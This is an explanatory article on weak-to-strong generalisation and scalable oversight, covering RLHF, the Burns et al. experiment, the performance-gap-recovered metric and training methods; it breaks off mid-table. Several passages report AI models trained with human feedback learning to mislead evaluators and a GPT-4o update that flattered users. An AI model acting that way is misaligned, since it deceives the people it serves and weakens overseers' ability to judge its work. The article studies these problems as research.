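# Weak-to-strong generalisation: training on a weaker supervisor's labels and combining many weak judgements

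## The problem of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the finding that a capable AI model trained on the flawed labels of a less capable one can become more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which reports an experiment at OpenAI where small language models stood in for human supervisors and large ones for AI systems that know more than people do. A related line of work combines many unreliable judgements into a single better one. Both address the problem that the usual ways of training an AI system rely on somebody who can recognise good work, and on some tasks nobody can do that reliably or fast enough.

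### How human judgement enters training

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of its training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across a huge amount of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, after each prediction. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

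Finetuning is further training of this kind, on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Each item pairs an input with a label, the output that the training treats as correct. The procedure doesn't check the labels, so it trains the model towards a wrong label just as strongly as towards a right one.

Suppose a programmer asks why an application loses data when two people save at the same time, and an AI system writes two answers. One is short and correct. The other is long, well organised and wrong, because its fix hides the symptom and leaves the fault in place. The label is a choice of which answer is better.

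Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns many such choices into a training signal. Developers first finetune the base model on examples of questions and answers so that it learns to answer questions. Then they collect human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model itself, which reads a question with an answer and gives the answer a score for quality. Finally, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People are too slow to judge every answer, so the reward model extends their judgements from a limited set of pairs to the answers they don't read.

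The standard way to fit a reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the probability that an evaluator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

The reinforcement learning step then raises the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive where this ends up if the optimisation runs to its optimum. For two answers to the same question,

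$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of an answer before this step, $q$ is the probability afterwards, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A small $\beta$ lets small differences in score move the model a long way.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as much of mathematics and programming. Where an automatic check exists and covers what people care about, the supervisor does not need to know the answer. But much of what people care about has no such check. A test suite can show that the application no longer loses data in the cases somebody thought to test, but not whether the explanation was honest or the design sensible.

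### When the evaluator cannot tell good from bad

The two formulas show that the effect of evaluators' mistakes depends heavily on their kind. In an invented example, if evaluators pick the correct answer in 75% of comparisons, the fitted gap in scores is log 3, about 1.1 in that answer's favour. Random errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it. If evaluators pick at chance, the gap is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the training. But if they pick the correct answer only 40% of the time, because the long wrong one looks more thorough, the gap becomes −0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that used to give the correct answer four times in five will then give it about once in fifteen. Collecting more comparisons from the same evaluators makes this worse, if anything, because the fitted gap will only reflect their mistaken preference more precisely.

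People do make this kind of mistake. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They then showed twelve programmers ChatGPT's answers beside answers written by people. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39% of the time. The sample was small and ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The participants' reasons are more relevant today. They liked how comprehensive and articulate ChatGPT's answers were, even when the answers were wrong.

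*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a human with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimises only the score. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points on a reading task, using a reward model built from general preferences, and by 14.3 points on a programming task, while correctness barely changed.

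Those figures are in doubt. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never saw the story the questions were about. The model in training saw a version cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When they supplied the full text, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one setting and did not repeat the human study, so the size of the effect under ordinary RLHF is unknown. They accept, however, that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

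A failure in a real product is better documented. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the likely cause to the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model had done well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect that it has become too good at pleasing them. However, the feedback in this case came from users, whereas standard RLHF uses labels from paid annotators.

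In all these cases somebody could eventually establish the truth. Burns and colleagues are concerned with cases where nobody can, such as when a system writes a million lines of extremely complicated code and people must judge whether it is safe and does what the user asked. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report AI writing 75% or more of their new code. They argue that this quantity threatens to overwhelm human review long before the content becomes too hard for experts to understand. With only four minutes to decide, an engineer who needs an afternoon to find the fault in the long answer is no better a supervisor than one who could not find it at all.

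### What "weak" means

Researchers call a supervisor weak for at least three different reasons, which often travel together and need not.

A supervisor can be weaker than the model it supervises because it is smaller. Burns and colleagues used supervisors with far less pretraining than the models they supervised. Size is easy to measure and vary, which makes it convenient in experiments, but it is only a proxy for how well a model can judge answers. A small model finetuned on thousands of expertly graded programming answers may well judge the two answers about lost data better than a far larger model that has never seen a graded example.

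"Weak" can also mean less accurate, in that the supervisor is wrong more often than the model it supervises would be if that model applied everything it knew. This meaning defines the problem, and it also covers human supervisors, who are not small models. Jan Leike, who co-authored the OpenAI work, defines "weaker" as "less accurate" in his essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Accuracy depends on both the judge and the task, so the same person can be a strong supervisor of short programs and a weak supervisor of long ones.

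The last concerns preparation. A zero-shot judgement is one that a model gives from a plain-language instruction alone, with no worked examples and no change to its weights, such as its reply to "which of these two answers is better?" The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), established this use of "zero-shot". The judge may be very large. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "weak" for off-the-shelf judges, some of them prompted language models and some reward models, because their scores are noisy and inconsistent. These judges had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the largest were slightly bigger than the 70-billion-parameter model whose answers they scored.

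If a student outperforms a large model that judged zero-shot, part of the gain may come from finetuning on the task, which the judge never had. This explanation is less plausible when the supervisor is a small model already finetuned on correct answers.

### Teaching and elicitation

A supervisor who is often wrong may still be able to help a model that knows more, if the training only has to elicit knowledge the model already has rather than teach it a new ability. A base model may well have read enough about databases to tell the real fix from the cosmetic one, and still not do so when asked, because nothing in pretraining singled out correctness as the thing to report. A supervisor who cannot diagnose the fault cannot teach the model to diagnose it. But if the supervisor is right more often than not on easier questions, those labels may be enough to show the model that they are meant to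 mark correct answers.

Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted. They hope the weak supervisor therefore only needs to draw out that knowledge.

Accuracy alone cannot reveal which of the two has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before finetuning, and that both kinds of training raise the score. They propose measuring how much information the model takes in from the labels. Present the labels one at a time, and before each update record how surprised the model is by the correct one, in bits. Then subtract the surprise that remains in the finished model:

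$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's surprise at label $i$ just before it trains on that label, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. Suppose two models start at chance on pairs of answers, where each label carries one bit of surprise, and finish at 90% accuracy with well-calibrated confidence, where the average is about 0.47 bits. One improves abruptly after 50 labels and the other after 50,000. Their scores before and after are the same, but the first has absorbed about 27 bits and the second about 27,000. The first looks like elicitation, because 27 bits can hold very little knowledge of databases.

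What counts as elicitation is a matter of degree. Li and Liu treat an answer as within a model's reach if the model can practically produce it within a given budget, so an answer that appears once in a hundred attempts is within reach if the budget allows a hundred attempts. Training that makes it the usual answer is then elicitation, however large the benchmark gain. Lambert finds the elicitation view a good description of light finetuning but expects it to fit the leading models less and less, because their developers now spend so much computation on reinforcement learning after pretraining. The case for weak supervisors therefore relies on the student having already learned the relevant things elsewhere.

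### Two responses to weak supervision

Ansh's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes two ways to proceed when the labeller is less capable than the model. Developers can strengthen the supervision until it is good enough for ordinary training, or they can accept weak labels and train the model to generalise correctly from them.

Strengthening the supervision is usually called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, and they want labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable when systems do outperform us. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. Read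 literally, both descriptions also cover weak-to-strong generalisation, as the essay *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* notes. Most researchers nonetheless reserve "scalable oversight" for methods that improve the supervisor, and this narrower usage is more helpful.

For the question about lost data, such a method might have a second model list the flaws in each answer before the programmer chooses. It might instead have two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, which is called debate, or split the question into parts small enough to check. Even plain conversation helped when Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable chatbot while answering specialised exam questions, and comprehension questions on stories they had no time to read. These people scored about 10 percentage points above the chatbot alone and up to 36 points above what they scored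 unaided. The study kept data from only four participants per task, on 100 questions each, and every question was multiple choice. Four years on, Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Weak-to-strong training does not try to improve the supervisor. The programmers keep labelling pairs of answers and making mistakes, and the aim is for the student to learn "which answer is correct" instead of "which answer a hurried programmer would choose". Both rules fit most of the labels, but the second fits better when one answer is long, well organised and wrong. Leike acknowledges that relying on the student for tasks nobody can evaluate means taking a "leap of faith". Some dispute that the method counts as alignment at all.

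Combining many judgements is mainly a form of scalable oversight, since it improves the verdict before any training happens. Ten models that each compare the two answers, with their votes weighted by how reliable each one seems, make a better supervisor if they are not all misled by the same polished prose. The combined verdict can then serve as a training label. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model of 400 million parameters on the pooled scores of their judges, and it kept 98.7% of the full system's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute. Their student was much smaller than its supervisors, and the aim was to save money. Leike proposes training a student stronger than its supervisors, by collecting human verdicts on debates between models and then training the most powerful model available to extend those verdicts to debates that no human has judged.

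## The original experiment: a strong model trained on a weak model's labels

OpenAI announced the experiment on 14 December 2023, in the first paper from its Superalignment team, which it had formed earlier that year to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Nobody had such a system to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model to stand in for the human supervisors and a large one to stand in for the more capable system. Researchers know the right answers on ordinary tasks, so they can measure how much the large model repeats the small one's mistakes. OpenAI also published code and offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems. Other groups have since repeated the experiment on open models, and researchers still use the design even though the original models are long out of date.

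### Three training runs

The experiment needs a dataset for which the researchers already have the correct labels. For most tasks, Burns and colleagues split the training data in half. On the language tasks, they put items that share a question or passage into the same half, which stops a model trained on one half from later labelling near-copies of items it has seen.

The first run trains a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the first half of the data with the correct labels. The supervisor then predicts an answer for every item in the second half, and these predictions are the weak labels. Because the supervisor was not trained on the correct answers to the second half, its labels contain the errors that a small model makes on new material.

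In the second run, a large pretrained model, the strong student, trains on the second half with the weak labels as its targets. It gets no correct labels and no information about which weak labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues call this "naive" finetuning because it treats the weak labels as if they were correct.

The third run measures the strong ceiling by training a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels from the same dataset. This copy and the student start out identical, so the difference between their scores comes mainly from the labels. The researchers then test all the models on the same items, which none of them trained on, and score their responses against the correct answers.

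Two details make the second run more realistic than it might sound. First, the weak labels on the language tasks and in reward modelling are probabilities. If the supervisor gives an answer a 55% chance of being correct, the student trains towards 55%, so a hesitant mistake does less damage than a confident one. The second detail is when training stops. Researchers would normally stop when the model's accuracy on a set of held-back correct answers peaks. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used its agreement with weak labels instead, since a human supervising a superhuman system would have nothing better. On the other tasks, they fixed the length of training in advance.

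### Performance gap recovered

The three runs give three scores, which Burns and colleagues combine into one number, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied every one of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would get 0. One that did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels would get 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would get a negative number.

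PGR allows comparison between tasks of very different difficulty, but it leaves out the scores themselves. In a side experiment with images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that was right 56.6% of the time, to label training images for simple classifiers built on two newer networks. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. The second student was more accurate, and had the lower PGR only because its ceiling was much higher.

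The ratio also becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen family on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons between safer and less safe answers. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the plainly finetuned student 88.79%. This gave the student a PGR of about 1,000%, and a variant of the training method reached 1,537.5%. The test set had 1,222 comparisons, so the 0.08-point gap between supervisor and ceiling is a single comparison, and each of the three scores varied by about half a point between training runs. If the ceiling had been one comparison higher, the student's PGR would have halved. These PGRs are noise, and Le and colleagues warn that the ratio is unreliable when the gap is small.

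PGR is meaningless when the supervisor outperforms the ceiling model. With a supervisor at 90%, a ceiling at 88% and a student at 86%, the formula gives 2, which looks like an excellent score even though the student is the least accurate of the three. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves the entries blank. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, had a similar problem when it repeated the experiment on 25 datasets. On four of them, the supervisor, student and ceiling model were all almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover, and the group left those datasets out of its further results.

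A student can also score above the ceiling. The ceiling measures only what one round of finetuning on correct labels gets out of the strong model, though Burns and colleagues describe it as intuitively "everything the strong model knows". In another of Le and colleagues' tests, a student from Meta's Llama family scored 90.8%, while the same model trained on correct labels scored 89.3%.

The most serious limitation is that computing PGR requires correct labels, both for the test items and for training the ceiling model. Those labels don't exist in the situation the experiment simulates. Researchers can therefore use PGR to test whether a method works on tasks people can already check, but not whether it has worked on one they can't. EleutherAI concludes that people relying on weak-to-strong generalisation would still have to verify the outcome with something more reliable than ordinary human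 supervision. Burns and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. They looked at the correct answers many times while developing their methods, so they might have ended up with methods that suited those particular tests. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

Researchers still use PGR as the standard measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two people spent a week tuning four of the most promising existing methods on small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23.

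### The models and the three tasks

All the language models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. They shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, but the largest was trained with roughly ten million times as much computation as the smallest. When Burns and colleagues write of a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, they mean a small model from this family, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released. Using a single family made the comparison cleaner because the supervisor and the student differed in little besides scale.

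The first task was a collection of 22 public benchmarks for language models, on subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues turned them all into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split each multiple-choice science question into one item per possible answer, and the model had to judge whether that answer was right. They balanced the yes and no items, so guessing scores 50%.

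The second task was solving chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The model received the moves of a game as text, up to the puzzle position, and had to write the best next move. A wrong answer can be any of dozens of legal moves, so guessing rarely works. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student, and the test used a further 5,000. Each weak label was the move that the supervisor rated most likely, with no measure of confidence. The models' pretraining data already included games between fairly strong players, though the moves played were not always the best ones.

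For the third task, Burns and colleagues used the private data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Each item is a conversation with two possible replies, labelled with the reply a human evaluator preferred. The model scores each reply, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a prediction of that preference. A prediction is "correct" if it agrees with the evaluator, who may have been wrong, so the word has a weaker meaning here than in chess. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the reward models agreed with these preferences, and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

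### What plain finetuning recovered

In almost every combination of supervisor and student, on all three tasks, the student was more accurate than the model that had labelled its training data. The size of the margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | Effect of a larger student under the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
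| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Roughly 10%; almost never above 20% | PGR stays low and roughly flat |

The last column matters at least as much as the middle one, because the experiment is meant to show what happens as AI systems pull further ahead of their human supervisors. A method whose PGR falls as the student grows is unpromising, even if it does well today.

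The results were most encouraging on the language benchmarks, where larger students copied less from their supervisors and gained more, even though they have more capacity to reproduce a supervisor's quirks. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. The median PGR was only about 25% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, and results varied widely between datasets. The basic finding has held up outside OpenAI. EleutherAI used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that had a gap to close. Its runs included an extra term in the training objective that rewards confidence, but this made little difference at that scale.

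In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the students got larger. Under the smallest supervisors, students of all sizes reached about the same accuracy, but the larger ones had higher ceilings, which is enough to lower PGR. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and trains a student with a ceiling of 50%, which reaches 30%. The PGR is 33%. A much larger student with a ceiling of 80% that also reaches 30% has a PGR of 17%.

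Burns and colleagues also tested the chess models on predicting the next move before any finetuning. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse after finetuning than before it. PGR doesn't measure this loss, because the formula compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, not with its own earlier performance. A student can therefore have a positive PGR even if training on its supervisor's labels made it less accurate. Because results were better when the two models were close in size, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which the supervision passes through models of intermediate size.

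In reward modelling, even small gaps were hard to close. The accuracies all lay between roughly 60% and 72%, so recovering a tenth of the gap improved accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

### Why the reward-modelling result matters most

Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to what people want to use weak supervision for. Developers can look up the answers to science questions and compute the best move in chess, but they have no such check on whether a reply is honest or does what the user asked. In RLHF, the reward model provides that judgement. Burns and colleagues write that, ideally, whatever they elicit from a superhuman model would be robust enough to serve as a reward model for training other systems.

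A PGR of 10% is far from that. If a weak supervisor picks the better reply in 60% of comparisons, and a strong model would reach 70% with correct labels, then a PGR of 10% means the strong model reaches only 61% after weak-to-strong training. It gets 39 comparisons in 100 wrong, compared with the supervisor's 40 and the 30 it would get wrong with correct labels. Training a chatbot with this strong model as the reward model would push the chatbot towards whatever the remaining errors favour.

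In the December 2023 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues wrote that their results as a whole were evidence that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". In the version published in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they changed "will likely" to "may". The second wording fits the evidence better. The low figures came from one private dataset and one series of models, and the experiment left out the reinforcement learning step, so it did not show how a chatbot trained with these reward models would behave.

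It is also unclear why reward modelling went so badly. The 2023 version leaves the question open. The later one suggests that the concept of which reply a person would prefer may have low salience in a base model, meaning that the model has no ready representation of it. This has some support, since the students' PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings. Part of the gap may also be knowledge that no supervisor could elicit. Training on the evaluators' own choices can teach a model their particular habits and house rules, which raises the ceiling, but a student that has never encountered those habits has no hidden knowledge of them. In that case, a low PGR would be weaker evidence of a poor grasp of good answers than it seems.

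Later results on open models are much less uniform, so 10% is not a fixed recovery rate for reward modelling. Le and colleagues trained reward models on six public preference datasets. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion, plain finetuning recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, which ranged from about 2 to 5 points. With a Qwen pair of similar sizes, the student did worse than its supervisor on three of the six datasets. On one of these, HelpSteer3, it scored 3 points below its supervisor although the gap was 3.5 points, so the poor result can't be explained by a tiny gap. The Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, unlike the base models at OpenAI, and this may have made human preferences easier to elicit.

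Le and colleagues also tested students on datasets other than the one they were trained on, which the original experiment had not done. They did this because a reward model in use has to judge replies that look different from its training data. The Llama student that scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 scored only 54.4% on a set of helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic, where guessing would score about 50%. Weak labels were only partly responsible, because the same model trained on the correct HelpSteer3 labels also fell, from 79.3% to 61.0%. Across all such transfers, the plainly finetuned students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained directly on the correct labels of the new dataset. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.2 of those points to the weak supervision, and the other 5.2 would have been lost even with a perfect supervisor.

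## Training methods that reduce copying of the supervisor's errors

Plain finetuning rewards a student for reproducing its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. Students don't learn all of these mistakes, partly because they train on limited data for a short time. Researchers have looked for methods that depend less on happening to stop training at the right time.

### How a student overfits to its supervisor

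A student can overfit to its supervisor's systematic errors even if it sees each training example only once, because the supervisor makes the same kinds of error on new examples. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Burns and colleagues trained reward models with a single pass over the data. Students not much larger than their supervisor typically improved throughout the pass. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end.

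Stopping training at the right moment would therefore help. When Burns and colleagues used correct labels to pick that moment, PGR rose by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language benchmarks it rose by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-back weak labels peaked. This method can't be used on a task without correct labels, but the gains give an idea of how much accuracy is lost late in training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a mathematical analysis of very small networks, shows the same pattern when data is plentiful. The student overtakes its supervisor early in training, then gets worse if training continues too long.

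High agreement between the student and the supervisor is another sign of copying. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right. A student that was always right would agree with it on exactly those 70%. If the student agrees with it on 85%, both must be wrong on at least 15% of the questions, so the student shares at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. The student might have made some of those mistakes without copying, but Burns and colleagues attribute the agreement to imitation because it was consistently higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three tasks.

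They also found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although larger models have more capacity to learn them. A much larger model seems to have difficulty reproducing a small model's errors, at least with limited finetuning data.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Plain finetuning uses cross-entropy, written CE below, which is high when the student gives a low probability to the answer that the label favours. Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

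$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

For a yes-or-no item $x$, $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The student's own answer, rounded, is $\hat f_t(x)$, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this rounded answer counts. Training with the formula is equivalent to ordinary finetuning on the blended label $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

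Suppose the item asks whether oxygen is the gas that plants take in for photosynthesis. The correct answer is no, but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the student gives it 20%. Plain finetuning pulls the student up towards 70%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 and a threshold of one half, the student's 20% is rounded down to 0 and the blended label is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so training moves the student slightly further towards "no". Even if the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 100%, the label would be only 0.25.

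The loss also reinforces the student's mistakes. If the correct answer is "yes", and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.4, the blended label is 0.225, and training pushes the student further from the truth. The method therefore relies on the student usually being right when it disagrees with the supervisor. Burns and colleagues start $\alpha$ at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the student first learns the task from the weak labels. They also reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the items count as "yes". This stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every item, but it requires a rough idea of how common each answer is and is only practical when there are few possible answers.

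With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a handful of cases, the student matched the correct answers better than it matched the labels it had trained on. But smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain finetuning. The loss also helped little or hurt performance when the two models were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

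The confidence loss also depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak label, such as "I think this is incorrect." The student could then imitate its supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This matters for human supervision because models trained on vast amounts of human writing may predict people's errors much more easily than a small model's.

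EleutherAI found much weaker evidence for the confidence loss in its replication. The loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of the 21 informative datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to a range of sizes in which Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit. EleutherAI also tried rewarding confidence without rounding the student's answer, and training only on items the student was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain finetuning.

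Burns and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting: penalising large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, restricting how much finetuning could change the model, and adding random noise to the labels. None gave a significant improvement, though the researchers did not tune each method carefully.

A different change to the loss has had more consistent, if smaller, success. Plain finetuning in effect minimises a measure of distance called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i w_i \log (w_i/s_i)$, where $w_i$ and $s_i$ are the supervisor's and student's probabilities for answer $i$. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles of supervisor and student, which gives $\sum_i s_i \log (s_i/w_i)$. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of only 5%. If the supervisor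 gives it 60%, the usual penalty is 1.14 and the reversed one is 0.70. If the supervisor gives it 99%, the usual penalty is 2.91 and the reversed one is 4.18. Reversed KL therefore penalises the student less for disagreeing with a hesitant supervisor but more for contradicting a confident one, so it offers little protection against a supervisor that is confidently wrong. Yao and colleagues report that the reversed losses did better in most of their settings. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) compared reversed KL with plain finetuning on three benchmarks with two supervisors, and reversed KL was ahead in all six cases, by 2 to 16 points of PGR.

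### Bootstrapping and generative finetuning

Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping in chess, where small gaps between supervisor and student had given better results. The supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels new data for a still larger one, and so on. They used two intermediate models and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. The largest students benefited most. Accuracy kept rising as students grew, whereas it had levelled off with direct supervision.

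In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling. This makes sense, because a larger gap between supervisor and student had not lowered the performance gap recovered (PGR) in those tasks. Even in chess the benefit can be small. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The final student solved 39.1% of puzzles, compared with 38.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Each student in a plain chain passes on the mistakes it has learned along with its improvements.

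For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues had more success with generative finetuning, which is extra training on the conversations without their ratings. The conversations included all the candidate replies, even those that evaluators rated worst. This training raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model got it too. When the researchers also stopped training at the best point, chosen with correct labels, PGR reached about 30–40%.

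Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the text may have shown the student what good replies look like. A fairer test would use only replies from weaker models. The researchers tried the method only in reward modelling, so its value for other tasks is unknown.

### Choosing which weak labels to use

One way to reduce copied errors is to remove wrong labels, but it is hard to tell which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but no longer helped at 70–80% accuracy.

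EleutherAI tried to use the student's knowledge instead. It trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, and dropped the 10% of weak labels that a classifier most strongly contradicted. Another test replaced the weak labels with the classifier's predictions. Both approaches did worse overall than plain finetuning. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of itself, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may already elicit nearly everything the model knows about these tasks.

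Relabelling can even reduce accuracy. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested Qwen1.5 models on eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and temporal reasoning. A student trained on an earlier student's labels was less accurate than that earlier student. They attribute this to overconfidence in the first student, which had rejected some correct weak labels, so the second student could not learn from them.

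Zhou and colleagues got better results by filtering the weak labels. They trained a classifier to favour answers on which the supervisor and student agreed and to reject the student's answers where they disagreed, then used it to select weak labels. A new student trained first on all the weak labels and then on the selected ones. With a supervisor of half a billion parameters, PGR rose from about 30% to about 50%. The method needs no correct labels beyond those used to train the supervisor, so EleutherAI's suggestion cannot hold for all tasks and models.

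Lang and colleagues replace the weak label with the student's own answer when the student probably knows the answer already. They train the student to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, using science questions with known answers from the ARC benchmark. On the new task, they use the student's answer if its predicted chance of being correct is above 80%. Otherwise they keep the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar items. The student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either Qwen-1.8B or GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives PGR on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA).

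| Supervisor | Benchmark | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Selective training |
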